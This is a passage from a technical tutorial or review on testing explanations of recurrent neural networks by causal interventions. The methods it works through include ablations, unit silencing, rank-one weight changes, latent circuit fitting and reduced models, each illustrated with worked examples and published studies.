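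The same reasoning applies to padding every review with 50 blank tokens. The 20 extra errors on the test set could easily be chance, but the 1,000 extra errors on the training set could be chance only if the padding changed the classification of around 250,000 reviews.

Although chance is ruled out, the effect may not be specific to the modifier plane. Training adjusted the initial state to suit the training reviews, so almost any sizeable displacement of it should reduce accuracy on them somewhat. The random plane was meant to control for this, but it is a weak control because in a network of 200 units a random plane typically contains only a tenth of a vector's length, so removing it barely moves the initial state. A matched control would displace the initial state by the same distance, at right angles to both the modifier plane and the left eigenvector that stores the total. An even more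 informative test would place the same word at the start and in the middle of many reviews and check whether removing the modifier plane reduces the word's weight only at the start.

Padding the input with blank tokens has an advantage over projection because it removes activity through the network's own dynamics. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo traced the extra weight of the last words to two modes with time constants of about 20 and 7 tokens. After 50 blank tokens, 8 percent of the slower mode remains and almost none of the faster one. Removing both modes directly shrank or eliminated the temporary part of a word's effect, which connects the change in accuracy to particular eigenvalues.

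### Keeping only a subspace

If the researcher keeps only the line direction of the integrator after every step, an input to unit 2 disappears before it can reach unit 1. The memory therefore never forms, even though the line holds any value placed on it. If the researcher instead keeps only the persistent mode, by replacing h with (ℓ·h) r, the state (0, 1) becomes (2, 0) and stays there. Anyone who claims that the line is sufficient therefore has to specify the projection, and whether the line is supposed to form the memory or only to hold it.

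Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, used both kinds of test on a network of 512 units. The network controls an agent on a virtual track and earns a reward by stopping it in a particular zone. On some trials, a signal indicates when the agent has reached the zone. On the others, the network has to work out the agent's position by adding up its speed. Using fixed-point analysis, they found a point attractor ahead of the agent's position while the agent moves, and a line attractor that holds the position when the agent stops without a reward.

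After every step, Hawes and Nolan converted the state into its principal components, changed some of them, and converted it back, rather than removing these attractors directly. Since the components are measured from the average state, setting one to zero sets it to its mean.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep the first 4 components | The network still tracks position but earns less reward |
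| Keep the first 15 | More than 99 percent of the reward at the usual speeds |
| Keep more than 35 | More than 99 percent of the reward at new speeds as well |
| Remove component 1, 2 or 4 | Position tracking and performance both suffer |
| Remove component 3 | Harm only at new speeds |
| Remove component 6 | Performance without the signal falls by 93 percent, but position remains decodable |

The network needs both of the first two components, which form a loop on which position on the track is easy to see. These two are not enough, so an explanation based only on that loop would be incomplete. Component 6 also matters even though it accounts for only 4.1 percent of the variance, so variance can be a poor guide to importance. Hawes and Nolan found similar results when they repeated the interventions on 92 trained networks.

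They also held the first two components at their values for one place on the track. When that place was far from the reward zone, the agent never stopped. When it was at the zone or just before it, the agent stopped all along the track. This is better evidence that these components represent position than the removals are. Damage alone could easily make an agent fail, but it would not explain why the agent stops everywhere with one set of values and never stops with another.

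### Silencing units

Neuroscientists often silence cells because they cannot remove an arbitrary direction from a brain's activity. In an artificial network, researchers can test which units an explanation depends on by silencing them.

Hawes and Nolan silenced each unit's output to the other recurrent units in turn and measured how far the most likely stopping place moved. They then changed the activity of small groups of units. Changing about ten units, fewer than 2 percent of the total, shifted the stopping place predictably if those units had scored highly in the first test. They needed larger groups when they chose units by their weight in a principal component. They also used randomly chosen units as a control, averaging the results over five draws. The comparison with heavily weighted units is more informative than this control, because units selected for their influence are bound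 to do better than random ones.

A fixed-point explanation can account for the difference. Principal components, like right eigenvectors, describe where activity lies, whereas left eigenvectors determine how much a perturbation affects later activity. Silencing unit i for one step changes the state by −hᵢ along that unit, so its lasting effect on a stored value should be −ℓᵢhᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the unit's entry in the left eigenvector. Comparing this prediction with the measured shifts would test the line attractor much more directly than either ranking does.

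In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) used silencing to connect whole arrangements of fixed points to tasks. They trained a network of 128 units on 15 tasks and found that tasks with a common requirement, such as remembering an angle, often shared fixed points. They call such a shared arrangement, together with the dynamics around it, a dynamical motif. They grouped the units by the parts of the tasks in which their activity varied most, and silenced a group for a whole trial.

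One group of units was active when the network responded after a delay. Normally, a ring of attracting fixed points stores the remembered angle, and at the signal to respond, the ring rotates into directions that drive the output. With the group silenced, the ring hardly rotated, and performance fell only on tasks with a delayed response. Silencing the group barely moved the fixed points of those tasks while the stimulus was still on. A second group mattered when the correct response was opposite to the stimulus. Silencing it barely changed the fixed points or performance in the ordinary version of the task.

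The other four of the six lesions form two pairs. Silencing the units for one stimulus channel harmed a task that uses that channel but not a task that uses the other, and silencing the units for the other channel had the opposite effect. The lesions for category memory and angle memory showed the same pattern. These pairs are more convincing than a single selective lesion, because a task that was simply fragile would fail after either lesion in the pair.

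The lesions still do not isolate the fixed points as the cause, because silencing a group changes the fixed points and the network's activity at the same time. In the delayed-response case, a researcher could train a new linear readout on the lesioned network's state. If the readout recovered the angle, the ring would still be storing it, and the failure to turn would probably have caused the wrong output.

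The boundaries between groups are also partly arbitrary, as Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge. They combined two neighbouring groups for each memory lesion. In networks whose units can take negative values, similar groupings existed but did not line up with individual units, so testing them would have required removing directions rather than silencing units.

### Unvisited states and backup routes

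An ablation also pushes the network's state by an amount equal and opposite to the component it removes, so it can move the state to places the network never visits. The lesions by Driscoll and colleagues certainly did this, because they set to zero the outputs of units that are otherwise always above zero. Some tasks survived, so the damage was not general, but the harmed tasks may still have failed for some reason other than the intended one.

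Hawes and Nolan checked for this problem after removing component 6. The activity stayed on the same looped surface, and each unit stayed within its normal range. To show that the check could fail, they multiplied all the recurrent weights by 1.1, which reduced the reward to 12.8 percent and drove the activity far from the surface. This is a good answer to the objection, although a normal range for each unit does not rule out abnormal combinations.

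Another objection is that removing a component can appear to do nothing even when the component is important. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point to earlier work on language models in which backup components, normally inactive, took over when another component was removed.

Accuracy can stay the same after a removal even in a network with no such backup. Suppose two copies of the integrator receive the same evidence, the output is their average, and the verdict is the sign of the output. If each copy stores 6, removing the first reduces the output from 6 to 3 and leaves the verdict unchanged. The same happens if only the second is removed, so accuracy would suggest that each copy is unnecessary.

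To detect this redundancy, the researcher should measure the output as well as the verdict, and remove suspected alternatives both separately and together. Keeping only one copy would also reveal the redundancy, because either copy alone is enough to produce the right verdict. In a nonlinear network, the second copy might become more active after the first is removed and restore the output completely, so the researcher should also record whether activity outside the removed direction changes.

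### Effects through an inactive pathway

An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units with activities (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. Only unit 3 does the copying, because unit 1 carries the input but has no effect on the output, and unit 2 can affect the output but is always zero.

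Now suppose we replace the state's component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 with its value from another run. If the input is 1 here and 5 in the other run, the hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5. This does not show that the direction stores the input, because the difference between the runs comes from unit 1, and the intervention activates unit 2, which is otherwise always inactive.

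Makelov and colleagues found what they consider a real case in GPT-2 Small, a language model, on sentences where it has to choose between two names. They searched one block of the model for the direction with the greatest effect. Replacing the component along that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent, but replacing the block's entire activity increased it by 8 percent. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the block's output, the reduction fell to 13.5 percent. The same check made little difference for a direction in the model's main stream of activity, where the reduction fell from 140.7 to 127.5 percent. A reduction above 100 percent means that the average preference reversed.

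Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such cases as facts about how networks distribute information across units. They point out that the 46.7 percent reduction changed only 4.2 percent of the model's answers, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so a single component can matter even if it doesn't change the answer on its own.

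Wu and colleagues also argue that the check rejects good explanations. In the copying network, the direction of unit 3 does the copying, but part of it, (0, −0.4, 0.8), cannot affect the output. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they use only this remainder to replace the input 1 with 5, the output is 1.8, so the direction loses 80 percent of its effect.

This result depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that scaling it to length 1 would make matters worse, but in this network scaling restores the whole effect. The scaled remainder is (0, 2, 1)/√5, which changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 1.6, 1.8) and gives an output of 5. However, the misleading direction has the same scaled remainder, so it passes too. Without scaling, the misleading direction keeps 40 percent of its effect and the genuine one only 20 percent.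 The check therefore cannot tell the genuine direction from the misleading one in a network with a single output number, with or without scaling. The block in GPT-2 has hundreds of outputs, so this problem does not arise there.

The objection also applies to recurrent networks. Suppose the four-unit network with an idle copy of the integrator is in the settled state (c, 0, c, 0), with the output at unit 3. Removing the direction (1, 0, 0, 1)/√2 once gives (c/2, 0, c, −c/2), and the output then decays from c to 0. This direction combines unit 1, which belongs to the idle copy, with unit 4, which is silent while the network holds a memory, yet the ablation makes the memory seem to depend on it.

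Two further tests expose the mistake:

- Remove the whole plane that contains units 1 and 4. The state becomes (0, 0, c, 0) and the output stays at c. It makes no sense for the memory to depend on one direction in a plane and survive the loss of the whole plane. The block in GPT-2 showed the same pattern.
- Let the state settle and compare it with ordinary states. The two copies normally agree, but after the misleading removal they settle at c/2 and 0, a combination that no ordinary trial produces.

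The left eigenvector's direction has a similar weakness when the memory is at rest. Removing it from the integrator's settled state (2, 0) gives (1.6, −0.8), and the memory disappears because unit 2, previously silent, now cancels it. Removing the line direction or the persistent mode from the same state gives (0, 0), so either is a cleaner test of where the network holds the value.

Principal components are safer in this respect. A component with any variance has zero weight on every direction in which the recorded states never vary, so it cannot include a pathway that was always inactive in those recordings. This largely protects the experiments on the modifier subspace and the virtual track. A direction found by searching for the greatest effect could include such a pathway.

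## Changing the connections that the explanation names

An explanation of a recurrent network often names the connections responsible for how its state moves, for example by claiming that one group of units silences another. To test that claim, researchers have to change those connections. Pushes and ablations change only the network's activity. Fixed points and the linear models around them describe how the state moves, but different connections can produce the same motion.

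### One linear model, two circuits

Suppose a memory unit adds up evidence from two sensory units, R and L. Each sensory unit outputs the sum of its inputs, limited to between 0 and 1. At every step, the memory unit adds R's output to its value and subtracts L's. Both sums are normally 0.5, so the outputs cancel and the memory unit keeps its value. A brief stimulus that adds 0.1 to R's sum raises the memory unit's value by 0.1.

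A context signal can block the effect of a small stimulus in two ways. An inhibitory connection can lower both sums by 1, to −0.5, so that both outputs stay at 0. An excitatory connection can raise both sums by 1, to 1.5, so that both outputs stay at 1. In either case the outputs still cancel, and a small stimulus no longer changes them.

The inhibitory and excitatory networks have the same recurrent Jacobian in each context. If the state is written as (memory value, sum of R, sum of L), the left eigenvector of the persistent mode is (1, 1, −1) when the stimulus is relevant and (1, 0, 0) when it is not. Both networks therefore have a line attractor and a selection vector whose direction changes with context. Their fixed points differ only in the resting values of the sensory units.

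Adding 0.7 to the connections from the context signal to both sensory units distinguishes the two networks. In the inhibitory network, the sums now rest at 0.2, so the sensory units respond again and the irrelevant stimulus affects the memory. In the excitatory network, the sums rise to 2.2, but the outputs stay at 1 and the stimulus still does not affect the memory.

Deciding which connections to change is harder in a trained network. A network of 50 units has 2,500 recurrent connections, and few of them mean anything individually.

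### A small circuit inside a large network

Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, look for a small circuit hidden in the connections of a large network. They write y for the large network's state, u for its input and x for the activity of the small circuit's nodes, and assume that

y = Qx

Column j of Q, written qⱼ, is the pattern of activity across the large network that represents node j. The columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so QᵀQ is the identity matrix. The nodes affect one another through a matrix of connections w:

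dx/dt = −x + [w x + w_in u]₊

Here w_in holds the input connections, and the brackets set negative sums to zero. An optimiser adjusts Q and the circuit's connections until Qx matches the recorded activity and the circuit produces the right outputs. The optimiser never uses W, the large network's recurrent connections.

W and w are nevertheless related, and the relation takes four steps to derive. The large network follows dy/dt = −y + [W y + W_in u]₊.

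1. If y = Qx at all times, then dy/dt = Q dx/dt. Substituting both equations and cancelling −Qx gives [WQx + W_in u]₊ = Q[wx + w_in u]₊.
2. Multiplying by Qᵀ removes Q from the right-hand side, leaving Qᵀ[WQx + W_in u]₊ = [wx + w_in u]₊.
3. Where all the sums are positive, the brackets change nothing, so QᵀWQx + QᵀW_in u = wx + w_in u.
4. If this holds while x and u vary freely in every direction, the coefficients must match:

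QᵀWQ = w and QᵀW_in = w_in

The derivation assumes that the columns of Q span an invariant subspace, which means that activity inside the subspace never leaves it. W can still have high rank, because it can contain many other connections as long as they do not carry activity out of the subspace.

In practice, the relation is only approximate. Langdon and Engel say this is because the fit is never perfect and because the states and inputs in tasks like theirs vary in only a few directions, while the fourth step requires them to vary freely.

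QᵀWQ can closely match w even if the subspace is not invariant, because multiplying by Qᵀ discards any part of WQ outside the subspace. A researcher can calculate the discarded part as WQ − QQᵀWQ, which should be small compared with WQ.

### Translating one connection into many

To add δ to the connection from node j to node i, the researcher adds δqᵢqⱼᵀ to W. Since the columns of Q are orthonormal, Qᵀ(W + δqᵢqⱼᵀ)Q equals QᵀWQ with δ added only to the entry in row i and column j. The added matrix has rank one and feeds the pattern qᵢ back into the units in proportion to how strongly the pattern qⱼ is present in their activity.

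An expanded version of the two-unit integrator illustrates what such a change can test. It has two identical memory units in place of the original memory unit, and two relays that always receive the same input in place of the input unit. Several wirings from the relays to the memory units produce identical activity on every trial. Q has one column for the pair of memory units, (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2, and one for the pair of relays, (0, 0, 1, 1)/√2. For each wiring in the table, QᵀWQ equals the original integrator's matrix, [[1, 1], [0, 0.5]].

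| Connections from relays to memory units | Evidence stored after cutting the first relay's connections to the memory units | Evidence stored after subtracting q₁q₂ᵀ |
|---|---|---|
| First relay drives both with weight 1 | None | None |
| Second relay drives both with weight 1 | All | None |
| Each relay drives both with weight 0.5 | Half | None |

Subtracting q₁q₂ᵀ takes 0.5 from each of the four possible connections. In the first row, this leaves the first relay with weights of 0.5 and gives the second relay weights of −0.5, so their effects cancel. The memory fails as predicted, even though the change removes no connections and adds two. A rank-one change therefore tests a pattern of connectivity and provides little evidence about the individual connections in it.

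### Two weight changes in a decision network

Langdon and Engel trained a network of 40 excitatory and 10 inhibitory units to judge either the colour or the motion of moving dots. A brief cue indicated which feature to judge, and the dots appeared after a 200-millisecond delay. The small circuit had eight nodes, two each for context, motion, colour and choice. It accounted for 96 percent of the variance in the network's activity on test data.

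In the fitted circuit, each sensory node excites the choice it supports, and each context node inhibits the sensory nodes for the irrelevant stimulus. Any circuit fitted to do the task might have had this arrangement, regardless of how the network worked, so Langdon and Engel shuffled the network's responses between types of trial and fitted new circuits. These circuits did the task almost as well as those fitted to the original responses, but their connections varied more. The connections of one such circuit had a correlation of 0.45 with those of the best original circuit, compared with 0.99 between two circuits fitted to the original responses.

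They then calculated QᵀWQ and the corresponding input connections from the large network, and found a correlation of 0.89 with the small circuit's connections. This is good evidence that the structure exists, since the fit was based only on activity and outputs. But a correlation doesn't depend on scale, so it would be just as high if every connection in the large network were half as strong as the circuit implied.

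Finally, they weakened connections in the small circuit, recorded how its choices changed, and made the corresponding rank-one changes to the large network.

| Connections weakened | Behaviour predicted by the small circuit | Behaviour of the full network |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibition from the motion-context node to both colour nodes | Colour influences choices on motion trials | Similar |
| Excitation from the red node to the right-choice node | Fewer right choices on colour trials | Similar |

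The change in the first row alters two connections but still has rank one, because both start at the same node.

Langdon and Engel show the agreement in plots of how often each system chose right, but give no statistic for how closely the plots match. A simple one would be the average difference across the task's 72 points, which are 36 combinations of colour and motion strength in each of two contexts. Varying δ in steps would be a stricter test, because the small circuit predicts the size of the effect as well as its direction. A matched control would be a rank-one change of equal size between two nodes whose connection should not affect these choices.

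Interpreting the behavioural result also depends on the match between connections, because adding excitation from the context pattern to the colour pattern could restore colour responses that something else had suppressed. The behaviour shows that this pattern of connectivity can control whether colour influences the choice. The correlation of 0.89 is the evidence that the trained network already contained the inhibition.

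### Circuits in 200 networks

To find out whether other networks use the same circuit, Langdon and Engel trained 200 networks from random starting connections. They fitted 100 circuits to each network and kept the ten that fitted best. Within one network, the connections of the best circuit had an average correlation of 0.98 with those of the other nine. The variance in connections across all networks was 4.3 times the average variance among fits to one network. The variance across networks seems to include the variation between fits. If so, nearly a quarter of it comes from the fitting.

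The circuits formed three groups. Most were in a balanced group that treats left and right evidence alike. In the other two groups, context inhibits one side's sensory nodes more strongly, but those nodes also excite themselves more strongly, which compensates. Circuits fitted networks from their own group significantly better than networks from another group, so the differences between groups are probably real.

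Langdon and Engel conclude that all three groups suppress the irrelevant stimulus, but this description fits the unbalanced groups only loosely. In one of them, the average response to irrelevant motion on colour trials shifts left instead of being suppressed, and a rightward bias in the colour responses offsets this shift. Applying both weight changes to networks from each group would show whether the shared description predicts their behaviour equally well.

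### The selection vector and the inhibitory circuit

Langdon and Engel regard the selection vector, which others have used to explain the same task, as a local linear description of the inhibitory circuit. They do so because, when they linearized all 200 networks and their best circuits, they found an approximate line attractor in each context, and the relevant stimulus overlapped more with the left eigenvector than the irrelevant one did.

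The example with R and L shows why the two explanations are compatible. Inhibition holds the sensory units in a range where small inputs have no effect, so the left eigenvector has no component along those units. (If we took the outputs as the state, the effective input would change instead.) But the excitatory network has the same left eigenvectors, so a selection vector that changes direction with context is not evidence of inhibition.

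Trained networks can use saturation too. In *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, Tolmachev and Engel (2025) trained networks, each with one of three kinds of unit, and fitted latent circuits to the ten best networks of each architecture. Context inhibited the irrelevant sensory nodes in networks whose units set negative sums to zero, as in the earlier experiment, and in networks whose units have a sigmoid output between 0 and 1. In networks with tanh units, whose output lies between −1 and 1, context drove the irrelevant nodes to their upper limit and the relevant ones to their lower limit. These opposing outputs cancelled until a stimulus moved the relevant nodes away from their limit.

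Tolmachev and Engel also found that networks with the first kind of unit became sensitive to irrelevant stimuli stronger than any used in training. This happens because a strong enough stimulus overcomes the inhibition. In the example, a stimulus of 1 raises R's output from 0 to 0.5 in the inhibitory network but has no effect in the excitatory one.

The agreement among the 200 networks therefore partly reflects the choice of unit, because units without an upper limit cannot use the saturating solution. The circuits also explained less of the variance in the later experiment. For units that set negative sums to zero, they explained 81 percent when each unit had to be either excitatory or inhibitory, and 71 percent without that restriction.

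### Predicting a weight change from the eigenvectors

A fixed-point explanation can make predictions about connections without a small circuit. Suppose a weight change alters the recurrent Jacobian by a small matrix ΔJ. With ℓ·r = 1, the eigenvalue of a mode shifts by approximately

Δλ = ℓ·(ΔJ r)

This follows from expanding (J + ΔJ)(r + Δr) = (λ + Δλ)(r + Δr), dropping the products of small terms, and taking the dot product with ℓ. The terms in Δr cancel because ℓJ = λℓ. Adding δ to Jᵢⱼ, the entry for the connection from unit j to unit i, therefore shifts λ by about δℓᵢrⱼ.

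In the two-unit integrator, the persistent mode has ℓ = (1, 2) and r = (1, 0), so its eigenvalue λ is most sensitive to the connection from unit 1 to unit 2, which is absent. Adding that connection with a weight of only 0.01 raises λ from 1 to 1.019, and a stored value then grows to about 6.5 times its size in a hundred steps. Deleting the connection that brings evidence from unit 2 to unit 1 leaves λ at 1. Testing how a network holds a value and testing how it receives one can therefore require changing different connections.

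In a nonlinear network, the weight change also moves the fixed point and alters the slopes of the units' activation functions there. So before examining the output, it is best to find the fixed points of the changed network and check whether the eigenvalue has shifted as predicted.

### Weak connections from outside the main subspace

A small circuit can leave out connections that are necessary for the task. Hawes and Nolan tested such connections in their 512-unit network that finds a reward on a virtual track. They used singular value decomposition to write the recurrent weights as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered from strongest to weakest, and calculated how activity in each piece drives the others. They could then cut a link between two pieces and convert the result back into ordinary weights.

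Activity in the two strongest pieces tracked the agent's position. Removing the self-connection of either one reduced the reward on trials without a signal to zero, whereas removing those of the fourth and later pieces had no effect. This fits the explanation that the two strongest pieces hold the position, but removing the weak inputs that either one receives from later pieces also soon reduced the reward to zero.

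Another experiment explains why. When Hawes and Nolan changed the agent's speed for a single step, the two strongest pieces represented the wrong position, and the full network corrected it at the next step. When they kept only those two pieces before the correction could happen, the error remained. The later pieces were therefore correcting the position, though each had only a weak influence.

Activity inside the subspace of the two strongest pieces depends on activity outside it, so the subspace is not invariant in the relevant sense. A latent circuit that explains 96 percent of the variance could miss a similar influence in the remaining 4 percent. Langdon and Engel's weight changes make this less likely for the two behaviours they tested, but would not reveal a correction needed only under other conditions.

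### A direction that carries information without driving choices

Langdon and Engel also compared directions from the small circuit with those found by correlation. They trained a linear decoder to estimate the strength and direction of the motion from the network's activity, and it explained about 53 percent of the variance on test data. Irrelevant motion on colour trials appeared as strongly along the decoder's axis as relevant motion did on motion trials, but it was suppressed along the circuit's motion axis.

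They then stimulated the network along each axis with equal strength. Stimulating it towards rightward motion along the circuit's axis shifted choices on motion trials, as expected, but stimulating it along the decoder's axis had little effect. In an earlier version of the paper (2022), Langdon and Engel explain that the decoder has to estimate motion on all trials, which biases it towards directions where context does not suppress the signal.

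The experiment shows that a direction can carry accurate information about a stimulus yet have little influence on the choice. The motion activity that the decoder detects may still affect the choice, because a decoder's weights need not point in the direction where that activity lies. Suppose unit 1 contains a signal plus noise and unit 2 contains only the same noise. The best decoder has weights (1, −1), which cancel the noise, but the signal lies along (1, 0). If the output is the sum of the two units, pushing the state along (1, 0) changes the output, but pushing it along (1, −1) does not.

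This problem affects the circuit's axis less, because each column of Q is used both to read a node's activity and to represent it. A fairer comparison would add a third push, along the average difference in activity between rightward and leftward motion.

*Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) describes another useful control. It adds 100 redundant neurons to a trained 100-neuron network with a two-bit memory. About 20 of them respond to the stored values, but the memory does not use any of them. Random connections allow the redundant neurons to influence the original ones, so if stimulating them leaves the memory unchanged, the reason is not simply that the two groups are unconnected. The control compares neurons that only carry a stored value with neurons that also help to compute it, by stimulating both groups in patterns that match the same value.

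Langdon and Engel also applied the latent circuit to existing recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. Irrelevant stimuli were suppressed along the circuit's axes, and the suppression was weaker when the monkeys made errors, as the mechanism predicts. But the fitted subspaces contained only 11 and 7 percent of the variance in the recordings, and nobody could change the connections in the monkeys' brains to test the circuit.

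### Random damage to the weights

In 2013, Sussillo and Barak added Gaussian noise with a mean of zero to every recurrent weight of their 100-unit pulse-averaging network, without targeting any mechanism. They tried a range of noise levels, with 50 altered networks at each level and 1,000 examples per network.

At a standard deviation of 0.006, the network's sheet of slow points was still in roughly the same place, but the state drifted faster on it, and a fixed point had appeared away from it. The output also drifted, but the mean squared error stayed below 0.01 on average, compared with about 10⁻⁷ before the damage. Always answering zero would give an error of about 0.17, so the network still did the task reasonably well. Sussillo and Barak had picked this level because it was large but left the network working.

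The result shows that the sheet does not depend on exact weights and that the search for slow points still works on an imperfect network. It is much weaker evidence that the sheet causes the output. The sheet and the output could both persist simply because random noise hardly affects either.

Robustness to random noise in the weights does not imply robustness to a targeted change. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.006 across 10,000 weights has a total size of 0.6, measured as the square root of the sum of squares, but its component along any one pattern qᵢqⱼᵀ is typically only 0.006. A rank-one change of the same total size along that pattern has a component of 0.6, which is a hundred times as large.

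Random damage can still provide a causal test if the researcher uses the differences between the damaged networks. Based on the formula for Δλ, this noise would shift a slow mode's eigenvalue by around 0.006, or by more if ℓ is long and less if the units are saturated. A shift of 0.006 changes a stored value by up to 20 percent over 30 seconds, the longest interval between pulses. This change is roughly consistent with the measured error. The shift differs in sign and size between networks, so the researcher can predict the drift for each of the 50 networks and compare it with the drift in that network's output. If the sheet stores the two values, the networks with the largest predicted drift should make the largest errors.

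## Building a reduced network that does the task

Pushes, ablations and weight changes all disturb a network that already works. A researcher can also build a reduced network that contains only what the explanation describes, then check whether it does the task. There are three ways to build one, and each shows something different.

Writing the reduced network by hand from the explanation tests whether the explanation is complete. If a line attractor and a few decaying modes are enough to classify reviews, equations that describe only these should classify reviews well. The equations don't use the trained network's weights, so their success doesn't prove anything about how that network works.

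Cutting the trained network down to the named parts keeps the reduced network closer to the original. If it still does the task, those parts are sufficient under the conditions tested. This does not explain how they work.

Fitting a small network to the large one, as Langdon and Engel did with their latent circuit, can reveal a description that nobody had thought of. A successful fit shows that a few variables can reproduce what the large network does, but the small network may do so by a different mechanism.

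### A ladder of agreement

A reduced network can agree with the full one in four ways, listed here from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

1. Accuracy: both networks get the same share of trials right.
2. Individual outputs: they give the same answer on the same trial, including the same wrong answers.
3. Internal trajectories: the reduced network's state follows the full network's state through each trial, under a mapping between the two.
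4. Responses to interventions: the same push, ablation or weight change alters both networks in the same way.

Agreement on one rung does not guarantee agreement on the next. Errors provide most of the evidence on the second rung, because two accurate networks agree on most trials simply by being right. Small networks can do well on this rung. Neuroscience News' *Tiny AI Models Reveal How We Really Make Decisions* reports that networks of one to four units match larger ones in predicting the choices of individual animals and humans in six reward-learning tasks.

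A flexible enough mapping between the reduced and full networks can make very different trajectories look alike, so the researcher should fit the mapping on some trials and measure the agreement on others.

### One variable in place of two

The two-unit integrator has an exact reduction. With inputs, its update is h(t+1) = J h(t) + x(t). Taking the dot product of both sides with the persistent mode's left eigenvector, ℓ = (1, 2), gives ℓ·h(t+1) = ℓ·h(t) + ℓ·x(t), because ℓJ = ℓ. Writing m for ℓ·h leaves a network with one variable:

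m(t+1) = m(t) + ℓ·x(t)

The table compares it with the full network after a single input of (0, 1).

| Steps after the input arrives | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the full network | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
| Reduced network | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The reduced and full networks reach the same end states, but their transients differ. The derivation is correct, since m equals h₁ + 2h₂ at every step. But h₁ + 2h₂ is the output the full network will eventually reach. Its current output is h₁, so the two networks' outputs differ by 2h₂, which halves at every step.

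Whether the difference matters depends on when the task requires an answer. Suppose the output has settled at 2 and a pulse of −1.5 then reaches unit 2. The reduced network moves to −1 immediately, while the full network's output is 2, then 0.5, then −0.25. If the answer is the sign of the output, the two networks disagree for two steps and agree from then on. Tests in which every trial ends with a long pause would not detect this disagreement.

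The reduced network also predicts the lasting effect of any push. A push of (0, 1) on the full network corresponds to adding 2 to m. Cutting the connection from unit 2 to unit 1 has no counterpart in the reduced network, because the derivation absorbed that connection into the 2 in ℓ. A reduced network can therefore match the full one on every intervention it can represent and still give no prediction for others.

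### Word counting with decaying modifiers

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo wrote reduced models by hand in 2020, after working out how their GRU handles words such as "not". A plain word-counting model gives each word a fixed weight β and adds the weights up. In their simplest extension for modifiers, a word that comes s positions after a modifier contributes

β (1 + α e^(−s/τ))

where α is the modifier's strength and τ its time constant, both learned separately for each of 400 modifiers. This solves the problem of negation, which defeated additive accounts. Take α = −2.5 and τ = 4.3, the average time constant of the GRU's slower modifier direction. The word right after "not" then counts −0.98 times its usual weight, the fourth word counts almost nothing, and the tenth counts 0.76 times its usual weight.

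More powerful versions learn three separate sets of weights for modified words, one for each correction term that described the changes in the GRU's input Jacobian. The largest version also treats the start and end of a review as modifiers, each with its own set of weights. The parameter counts below assume the 90,000-word vocabulary of the Yelp network.

| Model | Parameters | Yelp accuracy | IMDB accuracy |
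|---|---|---|---|
| Word counting | 90,001 | 93.57% | 89.47% |
| With modifiers that scale the ordinary weights | 90,801 | 94.76% | 89.90% |
| With separate weights for modified words | 360,801 | 95.40% | 90.68% |
| With start and end effects as well | 540,805 | 95.63% | 90.75% |
| GRU | – | 95.84% | 89.63% |
| LSTM | – | 95.05% | 91.59% |

On Yelp, the largest model closes about 90 percent of the gap between word counting and the GRU. The smallest extension in the table is arguably more impressive, since it closes about half the gap with only 800 extra parameters. Some of the largest model's gain could come simply from having six times as many parameters as word counting. Attaching the same number of extra weights to 400 randomly chosen words would be a useful control.

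The IMDB results are harder to interpret. The GRU beats word counting by only 0.16 points, while the largest extended model beats word counting by 1.28. A model that shared the GRU's mechanism should recover the GRU's advantage, not far exceed it. The GRU may have trained less well on IMDB. The LSTM did better, and the extended model recovers about 60 percent of the LSTM's advantage over word counting. We therefore can't tell from accuracy whether the extended model describes either network.

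### Equal accuracy from different mechanisms

Networks can reach the same accuracy in different ways. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, Turner (2021) found several distinct solutions even in networks of two neurons trained on one simple task, and traced the differences to the initial connections. The same holds for larger networks, where Qian and Pehlevan obtained alternative solutions with their penalty.

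Rival mechanisms for classifying the reviews are easy to find. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo cite earlier work in which counting pairs of words as well as single words significantly improved classification. A model that counts pairs can learn that "not bad" is favourable without a decaying modifier or any state at all.

Similar accuracy also doesn't show that two models give the same answers. Of the 40,000 Yelp test reviews, the GRU misclassifies about 1,660 and the largest extended model about 1,750. The reported percentages are consistent with the two disagreeing on anywhere from about 80 reviews, if their errors overlap as much as possible, to about 3,400, if their errors don't overlap at all.

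Even a large overlap would be weak evidence, because some reviews are ambiguous and almost any classifier gets them wrong. The reviews on which the GRU and plain word counting disagree would be more informative. Given the difference in accuracy, there must be at least 900 of them. If decaying modifiers account for the GRU's advantage, the extended model should usually agree with the GRU on these reviews, even when the GRU is wrong. The agreement between two GRUs trained from different random seeds would show how much agreement to expect.

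### Choosing which part of the weights to keep

Cutting down a trained network requires a rule for what to keep. An obvious one is to keep the strongest rank-one pieces of the singular value decomposition. The two-unit integrator shows how badly this can go. The strongest piece of J is

[[0.934, 1.058], [0.248, 0.281]]

which preserves 95 percent of the matrix, measured by the sum of its squared entries. But its only nonzero eigenvalue is 0.934 + 0.281 = 1.215, so a stored value grows sevenfold in ten steps.

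Keeping only the persistent mode gives a different rank-one matrix, rℓᵀ = [[1, 2], [0, 0]]. It approximates J with more than ten times the squared error, yet it stores values perfectly. After an input of (0, 1), its output is 0, 2, 2, 2. Similarity to the original weights is therefore a poor guide to whether a matrix does the same job.

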